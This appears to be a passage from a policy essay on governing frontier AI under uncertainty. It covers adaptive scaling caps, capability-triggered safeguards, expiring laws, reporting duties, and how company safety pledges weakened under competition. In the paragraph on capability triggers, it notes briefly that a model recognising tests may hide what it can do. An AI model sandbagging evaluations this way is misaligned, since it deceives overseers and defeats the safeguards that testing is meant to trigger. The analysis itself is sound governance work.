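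Frontier AI development goes against nearly all of this advice, with very large data centres and computing contracts that run into the 2030s. Many small data centres would be easier for society to do without but harder for inspectors to find, which is why Barnett wants computing concentrated in large monitored sites. Collingridge's remedy suits technologies whose mistakes stay where they happen. A dangerous model, unlike a faulty power plant, can be copied to thousands of machines within a day. For AI, taking small steps in capability and keeping older models available seems more useful than building small sites.

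Koh and Sanguanmoo formalise the small-steps rule. In their model, a company knows at least as much about a technology as the regulator does, but cares less about the harm or gains more from success. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up in each period, and raises or freezes the cap as news arrives. They prove that this "adaptive speed limit" gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company privately learns. The regulator does not have to penalise a company for staying below the cap, because it may be holding back in case bad news arrives. Of the policies that achieve this result, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would still want to follow later. But the model has only one company and one regulator, who can impose penalties of any size, so it does not show what happens when a rival abroad ignores the cap.

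### Rules that change with the evidence

Parson draws a similar conclusion for law. If governments must act before they understand a risk, they need to be able to tighten, loosen or redirect their rules later, and technical agencies would need more freedom to decide what the rules cover. He concedes that this would shift power from elected lawmakers to experts and raise questions about accountability. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) adds that institutions should state their uncertainties openly when they act, which makes it easier to admit later that a rule was wrong.

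One such approach is a rule triggered by a measured capability. A developer agrees, or a law requires, that if tests show a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the developer must put specified safeguards in place before going further. For example, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might need strong protection against theft and misuse before release. The expensive safeguards are required only if the capability appears, and the parties settle what counts as evidence before they know who will lose by it. But the rule works only if the tests detect the capability, and a model that recognises tests may hide what it can do.

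A law can also carry an expiry date. A mistaken limit then does less harm, because it ends without a majority having to repeal it. But if the danger is real, the limit is harder to keep, since supporters must win the argument again when the industry is larger. The 1899 ban on bombs from balloons expired just as airships were becoming useful. Congress banned assault weapons for ten years in 1994 and did not renew the ban in 2004. Expiry dates probably work better on a government's powers than on the protections it gives the public. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early-warning system for frontier AI, includes them among its safeguards against state abuse of the power to demand reports.

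Reporting duties let officials learn the truth sooner, and registers of AI chips raise the chance that a late limit would work, because officials would know where the chips were. Neither stops anyone from building anything. They are the closest real equivalents to the measure costing 10 in the example, though nobody has measured how much they would raise *q*. Some object that reporting duties lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers.

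Rules that are easy to change are also easy to remove. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their most powerful models, and the Commerce Department then proposed a regular reporting rule for models and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, when most of the information it might have revealed did not yet exist. Kolt and colleagues compared the order with the main Chinese and European rules and an American voluntary framework, and found that none specifies what information should lead to a change. Without such criteria, a new government can loosen a rule even when the evidence has not changed.

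### Do such measures hold under competition?

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most of these commitments were voluntary. Some had an effect. When several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, they released the models with additional safeguards. The safeguards added some expense and inconvenience for the developers but did not prevent any release.

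Pledges to stop have been weaker. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped the promise in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

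The worked example shows why a company would do this. Suppose one laboratory loses 50 by pausing while its rivals continue, and the chance of harm falls only from 10 to 9 per cent. The pause prevents an expected loss of 10, a fifth of what the laboratory loses. If a rule stopped all the laboratories, each might still lose 50, but together they would prevent the whole expected loss of 100 to everyone else. Anthropic's change of policy is therefore weak evidence about its sincerity and stronger evidence that a promise to stop alone will not last. A critic could fairly answer that the company knew it had competitors when it made the promise.

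OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest test of a capability trigger so far. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its framework, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026). On 1 September it confirmed that the model had reached that level. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers but limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The trigger changed what OpenAI did, but it held up the work for less than four weeks, and OpenAI both wrote the test and applied it to its own model.

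Legal duties cover competitors as well, at least within one jurisdiction, but competition can weaken them too. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were late, and wanted to lighten the burden on European firms. The same amendment added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material, which almost nobody would defend.

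The Montreal Protocol on CFCs shows that a changeable rule can become stricter while companies and countries compete. Scientific panels review the evidence at least every four years, and members can speed up the agreed cuts by a two-thirds vote, without ratifying a new treaty. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country could not profit by staying out and selling to members. No AI rule has a comparable arrangement. Because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, an agreement could deny those chips to countries that refused to join, but this would put less pressure on China as its own chip industry grew.
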